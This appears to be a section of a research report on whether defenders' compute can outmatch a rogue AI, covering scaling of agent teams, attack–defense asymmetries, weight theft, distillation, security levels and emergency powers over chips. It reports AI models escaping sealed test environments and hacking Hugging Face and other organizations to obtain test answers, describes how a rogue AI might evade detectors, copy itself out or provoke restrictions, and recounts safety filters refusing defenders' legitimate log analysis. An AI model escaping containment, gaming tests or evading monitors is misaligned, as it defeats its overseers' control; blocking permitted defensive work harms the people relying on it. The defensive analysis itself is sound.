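*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested teams of up to 30 copies of small open-weight models. On school mathematics, a single agent was right 34% of the time and at least one of 30 was right 54% of the time, but voting was barely more accurate than a single agent. When agents read one another's answers and revised their own, accuracy rose by about 27 points, whether each agent had one teammate or 29. Much of that gain probably came from the chance to reason, because agents had to answer before explaining in the first round.

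Averaging did little for rough numerical estimates. The share within a factor of ten of the truth rose from 31.6% for one agent to 33.4% for 30. Averaging cancels random errors but not errors that all the agents share. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, then N estimates are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) puts the correlation between different models' errors at about 0.65 when extreme cases have less weight. At that level, any number of models is worth about one and a half independent ones.

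These teams consisted of small models, and stronger agents may be better at recognizing another agent's good idea. But the limit on averaging would remain as long as the agents share errors.

### Training against search in board games

Board games allow a cleaner comparison between a better player and one that thinks longer. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex by having them play against themselves. Before each move, the networks searched through possible continuations. Jones found that a network trained with ten times as much compute needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well.

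By that exchange rate, a player with a hundredth of the training compute needs 225 times as much search to match its opponent. With 160 times as much search, a player can match an opponent that has about 75 times its training compute. Defenders might have to rely on extra search in this way if the best model had escaped and they no longer trusted their own copy of it. The evidence doesn't extend to an advantage of 1,600 to 1, because Jones varied the search only from 1 to 512 positions.

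Jones also found that a Hex player with twice the compute won about two-thirds of the games. A lottery gives the same result if each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. In this lottery, a player with 160 times the compute loses one game in 161. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

But a Hex program knows all the rules, sees the whole board and can tell when a line of play has won. Defenders searching for a rogue AI would have none of these advantages, and extra search helps much less when nobody can tell which option is best.

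### One master against a crowd

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game against more than 50,000 people who chose each move by vote. He won after 62 moves and four months.

Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked player, did less well in 2025, when more than 143,000 people held him to a draw, according to TarjeiJS's *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. The Pioneer's *Magnus forced into draw in showdown against 'the world'* reports that Chess.com, the host, had predicted that Carlsen would win by a wide margin. The game started from a shuffled arrangement of the pieces, which makes memorized openings less useful.

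Two games against different champions prove little, and it is unclear how much the crowd's size mattered. The players could debate each move for up to 24 hours, and The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (2025) mentions that they had mentors. A weaker player can often see that a move is good once a stronger one has explained it. The crowd may have succeeded because it contained or consulted a few strong players and had time to listen to them. If so, 143,000 weak players without mentors would have done much worse.

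### Attackers can concentrate on one target

An attacker may need to breach only one of the systems a defender protects. If each of 1,000 servers independently has a 99.9% chance of withstanding an attack, the chance that they all do is only 37%.

Automation used to ease this problem. A virus scanner costs almost nothing to run once someone has written it, so defenders could put it on every machine. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers 2025), a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) report, argues that frontier AI may change this. The best results increasingly require heavy spending on inference. Attackers can afford that for the few systems they choose, but defenders may be unable to afford it for everything they own. Large programs also contain so many flaws that a more expensive search keeps finding new ones.

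A small calculation shows what spreading out costs. Suppose both sides search the same program with the same model, their attempts are independent, and the defenders go first and repair whatever they find. Both sides find the easy flaws and neither finds the hardest. If the defenders make R times as many attempts, the chance that the attacker finds a particular flaw they missed is at most

(1/(R + 1)) × (R/(R + 1))^R.

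If the defenders make 1,600 times as many attempts to find a flaw as the attacker, the chance that only the attacker finds it is at most 0.023%. But if the defenders divide their effort equally among 1,600 programs and the attacker picks one, both sides make equally many attempts on that program, and the maximum rises to 25%. With twenty flaws at 25% each, the attacker would almost certainly find at least one that the defenders missed.

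The total stock of chips can therefore be a misleading guide to a single fight. A hospital facing the whole middle fleet cannot use the 16 million H100e unless somebody lends them. Renting an equal fleet at the spot price would cost it about $456,000 a day. But many hospitals run the same software, so one repair can protect all of them, and there are far fewer programs to search than machines.

Withers does not claim that attackers already have the advantage. The argument depends on how much future tools gain from more inference, and it applies mainly to well-resourced attackers. The price of a given level of capability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, so defenders can soon afford to run last year's best search everywhere, although by then attackers may have a better one.

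### Does extra spending help attackers more?

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) directly compared the returns to larger budgets in attack and defense. It tested attack with 39 hacking challenges and defense with 31 questions about two past intrusions, which the models had to answer by searching a company's security logs. The table shows how scores changed when the budget for each task rose from $0.80 to $2.10.

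| Model | Attack tasks | Defense tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% to 74.4% | 91.3% to 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% to 86.3% | 73.0% to 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% to 94.0% | 74.1% to 81.0% |

Opus and DeepSeek gained more on attack, while GPT-5.5 gained more on defense. Part of the difference is that Opus had little room to improve on defense and GPT-5.5 had little on attack. That does not explain DeepSeek's result. Even doubling its defense budget again, to $4.20, raised its score by less than a point. Kassianik and colleagues suggest that extra money lets an attacking agent recover from false starts, while an investigating agent that has missed the key clue often just runs more searches.

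The defense questions come from an old public exercise, and models may remember some of the answers. GPT-5.5 scored 55% from the questions alone, without any tools. The test also covers only investigating past intrusions. Defenders who search their own software for vulnerabilities do much the same work as the attack tasks require, so they can benefit from the returns on those tasks too.

### What defenders can do first

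Defenders have the source code, the network plans and the passwords, while an intruder has to discover from outside how a system works. Defenders also know which machines matter most, so they can protect the payroll system more heavily than the printers. This advantage is smaller in organizations that have lost track of their equipment.

Legitimate actors can also attack their own systems in advance, as often as they like and without risk of getting caught. Repeated attempts work well here because a successful break-in is easy to recognize. But the benefit depends on fixing the flaws they find, and maintainers have not yet patched most of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them.

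An intruder has to avoid every detector. If an intrusion takes 20 steps and each has an independent 10% chance of setting off an alarm, only 12% of intrusions stay hidden. An attacker who tries 20 times would probably get through unseen at least once, but about 17 or 18 of the attempts would alert the defenders. Repeated attempts are much less useful to an attacker when failures expose it. The odds of staying hidden improve if the detectors share blind spots or nobody reads the alarms.

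Defenders can also catch an intruder by detecting its communications. Withers recounts that defenders uncovered the extent of the SolarWinds breach, a Russian compromise of widely used network software, partly by identifying and redirecting the attackers' messages. An AI that could work alone inside a network would need to send fewer messages. But most hacked machines are not powerful enough to run a strong model, so a rogue AI would often have to keep exchanging data with its own servers.

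### Tasks that reward numbers

In 1972, the psychologist Ivan Steiner sorted group tasks by how the members' work combines, and Fortuna and Bertalanič apply the same scheme to AI agents. Four of his task types fit a contest with a rogue AI.

| Type of task | What decides the result | Example | Value of more agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | The total work done | Checking customer accounts | High, nearly in proportion to their number |
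| Disjunctive | The best attempt | Finding a way into a server | High if success is possible and easy to recognize |
| Compensatory | The average judgment | Estimating how far a rogue AI has spread | Low if the agents share errors |
| Conjunctive | The weakest part | Keeping every server secure | High only if there are enough agents for every part |

The same event can be a different type of task for each side. To eliminate a rogue AI, defenders must find every copy, while the rogue AI needs only one to survive. Keeping it too small to threaten a government is closer to an additive task, because each machine the defenders clean makes it weaker. Defenders' superior numbers are therefore stronger evidence that they can keep control than that they can prevent all serious harm.

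## What stolen or leaked weights change

Someone who steals a frontier model's weights gets the result of hundreds of millions of dollars of training by copying a file. The file isn't very large. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, as by far the largest open-weight model. At four bits per parameter, its weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one consumer hard drive.

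### The cost of training and the cost of running

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5×10²⁶ operations. At peak speed, the smallest rogue fleet, with 1,000 H100e, would need eight years to repeat that training. A real run might take five times as long, because developers often train with 16-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs at half its 8-bit speed, and because the chips might reach only 40% of their peak. The smallest fleet would then need 40 years, and the largest about five months.

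With the weights, the same fleet could start work at once. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 200 billion operations to produce each one. At peak speed, 1,000 H100 equivalents could produce about 10 million tokens a second. Processing the input and waiting for memory might cut this to 5% of peak, or about 500,000 tokens a second.

| Rogue fleet (H100e) | Time to repeat the training | Output with the weights (tokens per second) | Agents at 50 tokens a second |
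|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 years | 500,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 5 million | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 5 months | 50 million | 1 million |

Agents that read a lot of code for every line they write would produce perhaps half this output, but even then the smallest fleet would have 5,000 agents.

The difference in cost is just as large. At the spot price of $1.90 an hour for an H100, repeating the training would cost about $670 million, while running the model on 1,000 H100s costs about $46,000 a day. The $670 million covers only the final training run. A thief also avoids paying for the earlier experiments, which took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024.

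### What a thief does not get

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a nation's power to depend both on how capable its AI systems are and on how many chips it has to run them. The same should be true of a rogue AI, and stealing weights gives it capability but no chips. If OpenAI ran the stolen model on all the compute it had at the end of 2025, it would have 17 million agents, while the smallest rogue fleet would have 10,000. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, which governments can track and withhold, but the comparison doesn't extend to weights, because a thief can copy them while the developer keeps the original.

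The thief doesn't get the next model either. To build one, it would need a great deal of compute and the developer's methods, which the weights alone don't directly provide. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that such methods are spread across code, documents, experimental systems and what employees know, rather than stored in a single file as weights are.

A rogue AI might do better than a human thief if it had worked as a research agent inside the company, because it could have read much of the code and many of the experimental results. Some insights are also short enough to pass on in a brief conversation. The AI would still lack the chips to test new ideas at its former owner's scale.

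Developers' filters and monitors run as separate software, so a thief who copies a model's weights doesn't get these safeguards. This handicaps the defenders, who would be running the same model as the thief but with more restrictions.

### Theft, leaks, open release and distillation

Theft is one of several ways outsiders can get a model's abilities. A thief copies the weights against the developer's wishes and usually keeps quiet about it. An AI that copies itself out of its developer's servers is also a thief in this sense. In a leak, someone makes the weights available to anyone who wants them, as happened in 2023 when somebody posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with researchers. In an open release, the developer publishes the weights itself.

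Distillation trains one model on another's outputs without copying its weights. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, therefore distinguishes authorized distillation from adversarial distillation, which the original model's owner has not permitted.

After a leak or an open release, everyone can study the model, find out what it can do and prepare, but after a secret theft the defenders may not know that they have an opponent. A distiller depends on continued access to the original model, which the developer can cut off, but nobody can recall copied weights.

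### How much theft adds to what anyone can download

The 40 years in the table overstate what a rogue AI gains from stealing weights, because it would be unlikely to train a model from scratch when it could download one. A better baseline is the best open-weight model available at the time, so theft adds roughly the gap between that model and the frontier.

Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months for early 2026 by comparing each day's best open-weight model with the best models overall at earlier dates, and finding the most recent date when the leader was not significantly better. The lag rises to six months if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the older leader. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later results for particular skills, including a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The UK AI Security Institute has measured the lag in hacking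 and related skills, and *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks.

| Measure | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| All capabilities, 2023 to October 2025 (Epoch AI) | 3 months |
| All capabilities, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| Cyber skills, mid-2026 (UK AI Security Institute) | 4 to 7 months |
| Visual reasoning, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |
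| Cyber skills, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |

The lag is longer on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, plausibly because open-weight developers tune their models more heavily to public ones. This is a reason to distrust some impressive scores. In Moonshot's own figures, for example, which scaling01 cites, Kimi K3 beats Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

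The gap also seems wider on long tasks. The UK institute found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good at short hacking tasks as a Claude model from February, but on longer exercises it only matched one from the previous November. A rogue AI would have to manage long tasks on its own, so the lag of about seven months is more relevant to it than the lag of about four. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber operations than the strongest closed American models, although it was probably the best open-weight model when it came out.

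A lag of seven months seems a fair working figure. If effective compute grows 50-fold a year, which is the best guess, that lag is worth about a tenfold increase in training compute. A four-month lag would be worth a factor of about four, and a ten-month lag a factor of 26. Such a gain is large for the smallest rogue fleet, but much smaller than the difference between having a good model and having none.

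These figures apply to models that developers have released. Stealing an unreleased model would add however many months the developer has been holding it back. The gain would be greatest if a dangerous ability had just appeared, as with the models that found weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

Restricting open-weight models could make theft more attractive. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* mentions reports that the White House is considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. If all developers stopped releasing weights, the best downloadable model would fall another month behind the frontier every month. After a year, a stolen frontier model would be about 19 months ahead of the best downloadable one, instead of seven. An American ban would have little of this effect, because Chinese companies could keep publishing their models and a rogue AI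 could keep downloading them.

### How quickly a stolen model loses its value

A stolen model stays the same unless the thief can improve it. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so the frontier would be 3.5 points ahead of the stolen model after three months and 8 points ahead after seven. Eight points is also the average gap between the best closed and open-weight models in early 2026. If closed and open-weight models keep improving at the same rate, the thief could download an equally good model for free after about seven months. The gap could be anywhere from 7 to 11 points, so this could happen six to nine months after the theft.

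As newer models appear, a stolen model loses only its relative advantage. If it can find a serious flaw in a hospital's software today, it will still be able to find that flaw a year later, but by then a newer model may have found it first and the hospital may have installed the repair. The stolen model therefore loses value quickly against organizations that install repairs promptly and slowly against those that don't. The loss hardly matters for an attack that takes a week to prepare.

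The thief could also try to keep up. A rogue AI with 100,000 H100e might do some serious training of its own, while one with 1,000 would have to rely on other people's models. Stealing a newer one carries a risk that a human thief doesn't face, because the newer model may have different goals and the rogue AI would have to control it or persuade it to cooperate. Distilling a newer model might be safer, since the rogue AI could choose which skills to train on and could test the result.

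### Distillation on an industrial scale

Companies have documented distillation far better than theft. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it had attributed further campaigns to seven labs in China, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives counts for five of them.

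| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

In February, Anthropic had counted 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, one-eightieth of the number it later saw in two weeks. MiniMax's exchanges seem to have been about 7,700 tokens each. If Alibaba's were as long, Alibaba collected more than a trillion tokens. That estimate may be too high, but about 4 billion tokens were enough to distill DeepSeek-R1.

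Other sources support the general picture. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the NSA and two other US agencies jointly warned about the campaigns in September. They named six Chinese companies and put the amount extracted since 2024 at billions of tokens. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and reported in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) that the methods are becoming more sophisticated.

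Still, these are mostly accusations by interested parties. Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses, and it cites the campaigns to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, which it has long supported. The counts of exchanges are probably more reliable than the claim that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on those exchanges.

The campaigns suggest that a rogue AI could slow the decline of its own model in the same way. Alibaba used more than 3,500 false accounts to reach nearly 3 million exchanges a day, even though the company it targeted was looking for such behavior. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A rogue AI would need money to do this, and chips to train on what it collected. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips, and this requirement would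 also limit the smaller rogue fleets.

Developers can make distillation harder. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to extract cyber skills from Claude Fable and gave up because of the model's safeguards. But Zhipu's employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker protection. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that many Chinese developers similarly turned to Gemini after Anthropic and OpenAI made access more difficult. One developer's safeguards therefore achieve little if a rival with an equally good model has weaker ones.

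Blocking questions about dangerous subjects may not be enough either. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distilling general reasoning can help a model reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, even when the training material contains little about biology or hacking. The original model's safeguards don't carry over to the distilled model.

### How well developers protect their weights

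Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels for model weights in a 2024 report for RAND, an American research organization. Each level corresponds to the attackers that a developer should be able to stop. The report considers 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose head co-wrote the report.

| Security level | Attackers it is meant to stop |
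|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies |

It is hard to tell how secure the leading developers are because their security levels are not public, according to *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights. Anthropic, which uses its own scale, said in May 2025 that its protections for Claude Opus 4 should stop most attackers, including organized criminals, but not states that specifically target the company. That would be somewhere around SL3.

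SL5 is still mostly a goal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) gives a first version of the requirements for a data center that could plausibly withstand attacks by such states, whose expertise may be years ahead of what is publicly known.

The levels describe human attackers as they were in 2024. AI has since made weaker attackers more dangerous, so a defense built to stop amateurs in 2024 may no longer stop them. Anthropic's September report describes a hacktivist, financially motivated individuals and a state spy who each used AI to sustain attacks on several victims. A year earlier, such campaigns would have needed many skilled people.

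Unlike most thieves, a rogue AI already runs on the developer's machines, and it may have legitimate access to code and internal tools, as an employee would. SL3, the first level meant to stop insiders, is therefore the minimum that would help. Even SL3 may be too low if the model is better at hacking than the criminals SL3 was designed to stop.

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a sealed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to find the answers to a test. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they reached hundreds of stored secrets (in software, usually passwords and access keys). According to the Center for AI Safety, the models were loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI noticed.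 Anthropic then checked its records and found that Claude models had hacked three organizations from supposedly sealed environments, starting as early as April.

The Center for AI Safety's account describes hacking and stolen data but no copying of weights. In the best-known criminal case, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centers, not model weights.

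No theft of frontier weights has been documented, but that is only weak evidence that none has happened. A company may not notice a theft, just as OpenAI did not notice for days that its models had escaped, and a company that does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet. The Center for AI Safety expects that making computers secure enough to contain highly capable models will take years. If that is right, Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model, partly to secure its weights, is enough time for only a small part of the improvement needed.

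## How much compute could be redirected to defense in a crisis

Legitimate actors have far more chips than any of the three rogue fleets, but most of those chips are busy with other work. Before defenders can use them, somebody has to stop that work, load a suitable model and give it something useful to do. For any stated time, mobilizable compute is therefore a product:

mobilizable compute = operating stock × share released × share able to run a suitable model × share usable on defensive tasks

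A chip counts as released if its owner, or the customer renting it, gives it up voluntarily or under a legal order. A model is suitable if it is good enough for the work and doesn't refuse to do it. A chip is usable on defensive tasks if the agents running on it have the logs, source code or network access they need, and permission to act on what they find.

Nobody seems to have measured these shares, so the percentages in the table are assumptions, though two of them have some basis. The 40% for the first hour is the share of computing power in Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which can run a trillion-parameter model efficiently. The 10% released within a week is what defenders would get if the five leading AI developers, which use about 38% of the operating stock, gave up a quarter of their compute.

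| | One hour | One week | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating stock (H100e) | 16 million | 16 million | 16 million |
| Share released | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| Share able to run a suitable model | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Share usable on defensive tasks | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| **Mobilizable compute (H100e)** | **3,200** | **240,000** | **1.9 million** |
| Ratio to a rogue fleet of 1,000 | 3.2 to 1 | 240 to 1 | 1,900 to 1 |
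| Ratio to a rogue fleet of 10,000 | 1 to 3 | 24 to 1 | 190 to 1 |
| Ratio to a rogue fleet of 100,000 | 1 to 31 | 2.4 to 1 | 19 to 1 |

On these assumptions, the middle rogue fleet has three times as much compute as the defenders in the first hour. After three months the defenders are well ahead of every fleet, but their advantage over the largest is 19 to 1, compared with 160 to 1 if all the world's compute is counted. This assumes the rogue fleet doesn't grow. If the largest fleet doubled every month, it would reach 800,000 H100e in three months and the ratio would be back to 2.4 to 1. But about 40 million H100e are probably operating by now, which would make all the defenders' figures 2.5 times as high.

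The share of chips released is the tightest limit in all three columns. In the first hour, if nothing else changed, the total would rise 100-fold if every chip were released, 20-fold if every released chip had defensive work to do, and 2.5-fold if every chip had a suitable model. After three months, the corresponding gains are 3.3-fold, 2-fold and 1.25-fold. This order could be wrong for the first hour. While nobody knows what is attacking, it is quite possible that fewer than 1% of the released chips would have defensive work to do, which would make the lack of work the tighter limit.

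### How many chips are idle

Idle chips would be the easiest to redirect, but there may soon be few of them. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them with a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold. At those rates, the ratio of demand to capacity would grow about 2.9-fold a year. With Li's later figure of 4.6-fold growth in capacity for agents, it would still grow about 2.2-fold.

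Demand is growing faster than supply, but how much capacity is spare today is much less certain. Worldwide traffic was about 5 billion tokens a second, including the tokens that models read, and the GB200s and GB300s alone could have handled all of it running a model like Kimi K2.6, at least for short and medium contexts. Epoch AI also estimates that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as Apple reportedly allows or as Meta's engineers reportedly do, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second, compared with a supply of 6 billion for typical coding requests. Demand would overtake supply in less than five months if it started at 4 billion, or in a little over three years if it started at 200 million.

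There are already signs of a compute shortage. Anthropic has cut its customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to use its models at other times. This suggests that defenders would find more idle chips overnight in the US than on a weekday afternoon. Epoch AI expects the price of tokens from large models to rise if demand keeps outpacing supply, which would make it more expensive for owners to give up compute for defense.

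A shortage helps defenders slightly, because chips that are serving customers already have a good model loaded. Operators can switch these chips to defense as soon as they cut off customers' requests. Idle chips and chips in a training run have to load a finished model first.

### Whose work could stop

A cloud company cannot simply hand over chips it has rented to customers such as OpenAI or Anthropic, so those customers would decide whether to redirect much of the most useful compute. The times in this table are rough guesses.

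| Work on the chips | Who can stop it | How soon | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs sold as interruptible | The cloud company | Minutes | Delays for customers who accepted the risk |
| Training and experiments | The AI developer | Hours | Later models |
| Recommendations and advertising | Companies such as Meta and Google | Hours to days | Revenue |
| Chatbots and agents for customers | The AI developer, by rationing | Hours | Disruption to businesses that rely on them |
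| Reserved capacity for hospitals, banks and others | The customer, or a government order | Days or longer | Services that people depend on |

In the first hour of a crisis, compute for defense could most easily come from interruptible jobs. Cloud companies sell some capacity at a discount because they can take it back at short notice, often two minutes or less. Over the first week, the best source is training, because developers regularly save their progress and can resume a run where it stopped.

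The industry as a whole could bear the cost. At the spot price of $1.90 per H100-hour, releasing 10% of the stock for a week would cost about $510 million. Releasing 30% for three months would cost about $20 billion, a small fraction of the hyperscalers' capital spending for 2026. But a developer that stops training while its rivals continue falls behind, so each company may wait for the others to act first, or for a government to promise to pay.

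### What emergency law allows

The main American law for redirecting compute in a crisis is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Title I lets the President require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The Act also protects a company from damages if obeying such an order makes it break another contract, which would solve much of the problem of compute already reserved by other customers. Before using these powers on a material, the President has to find that it is scarce and critical to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without causing real hardship in the civilian market.

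A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 would restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This would add only a short step, since the President can declare a national emergency. Expiry is a more immediate problem. Most of the Act's powers were due to lapse on September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), drafted for a stopgap spending law, moved the date to December 11, and GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that the President signed the stopgap in early September. Congress may well renew the powers again, but a rogue AI could act during a lapse.

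Recent presidents have used the Defense Production Act for medical supplies, minerals and energy. President Trump used it in October 2026 to raise oil production (Jeyaretnam, 2026). VPA (2024), a policy group at Vanderbilt University, proposed that the government use it to buy AI chips for a public cloud, and CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* argues that its application to AI "can be substantial". However, buying chips for a new cloud would take months or years, so it would not help in the first week of a crisis. The Act's power to allocate existing resources is more relevant, but the law firm Jones Walker describes it as largely untested since the Korean War.

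No government seems to have published a plan for allocating compute in an emergency. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026) shows what one might look like. It sets out who is responsible for Title I orders in both normal times and emergencies, so officials don't have to work this out after a crisis has started. Emergency powers over electricity can already affect data centers. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) describes an October order that lets a power distributor move large customers to backup power, but the order doesn't give the government control over what the chips compute.

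A dispute in February 2026 gives some idea of how compulsion would work on an AI company that resists. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act if Anthropic did not accept the Pentagon's terms within three days. Anthropic was refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, concludes that the legal answer depends on what the government demands. An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said that nobody had ever used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. By the end of the week, Lawfare reports, the administration had apparently dropped the threat and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk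 instead.

The government would presumably have a stronger case for using the Act on chips than on models, because paying a cloud company to put a government job first is much closer to its ordinary use than forcing a developer to remove a model's restrictions. But even the threat against Anthropic came with a three-day deadline. Legal orders would probably add no compute in the first hour and little in the first week, so the table assumes a large release only after three months. The orders would also apply only to compute under American authority, not to the roughly 28% in other countries.

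### The order that cut off two models

The government acted much faster when it wanted to stop people from using a model. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its other models kept working. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order.

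Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. It objected that the technique had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The likely legal basis was a 2018 export control law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) explains that the department had often sent such letters about chip exports to China but had never imposed a restriction this broad. The department withdrew the order on June 30, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

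An order like this reduces the share of chips able to run a suitable model, though not the total number of chips. Eighteen days is longer than the first two periods in the table. Even if Anthropic had been able to separate American users from everyone else, a hospital in Britain or Japan would still have lost both models. A rogue AI running on stolen weights would have been unaffected, and it might deliberately provoke such an order by publishing a way around a model's safeguards.

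### The models that refused to help Hugging Face

In July 2026, defenders at Hugging Face could not use commercial frontier models to analyze an attack on the company's servers by OpenAI's escaped test models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first sent logs of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions to frontier models through commercial services. The services' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and code, and the filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

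Other reports agree on the main point, though they probably all depend on the company's account. Hugging Face did not name the models that refused, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. Forlini (2026) writes in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the company used GLM-5.2 both to detect and to understand the attack. But Hugging Face says that an existing monitoring system, which also uses language models, raised the alarm, and that GLM-5.2 analyzed the attack afterwards. So the refusals made the investigation harder but did not stop the company from noticing the attack.

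Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told Forlini that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". His business depends on open models. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, used the case to argue against restrictions on American models. Hugging Face was more careful in its own post, writing that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

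Developers could approve trusted defenders in advance, as Anthropic already does for some security researchers through Project Glasswing. Hugging Face advises companies to test a model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack. That advice is sensible, but a rogue AI could download a model at least as good.

The case also shows how little compute some defensive work needs. If each logged action took 1,000 tokens, the log would total 17 million tokens. By Epoch AI's calculations for Kimi K2.6, one rack of 72 GB200s could read that much in a few seconds. Even if the agents reread everything a hundred times, they would need the rack for only several minutes. A company in Hugging Face's position needs one small cluster with a model that will read the logs, not a share of the world's 16 million H100e. Mobilizing hundreds of thousands of chips would matter more if thousands of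 organizations were attacked at once, or if defenders had to search huge amounts of software for flaws.

### What officials had ready

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour RAND exercises, begun in spring 2025, that tested how senior officials might respond to a rogue AI. The players took the roles of the President's senior national security advisers. They first learned that a cyberattack by an unknown attacker on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. One week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had started taking over factories.

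In the first round, players could not choose a response because the options for different attackers were incompatible. They thought the United States should prepare for war if China was responsible, but they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly if it was a rogue AI. They identified some steps that made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. Moving compute to defense also seems to make sense in either case, because somebody has to search the logs whoever the attacker is. Officials would need to be certain before treating the attack as the work of a rogue AI, but if they waited for that certainty to move compute, the first week in the table would pass before they started.

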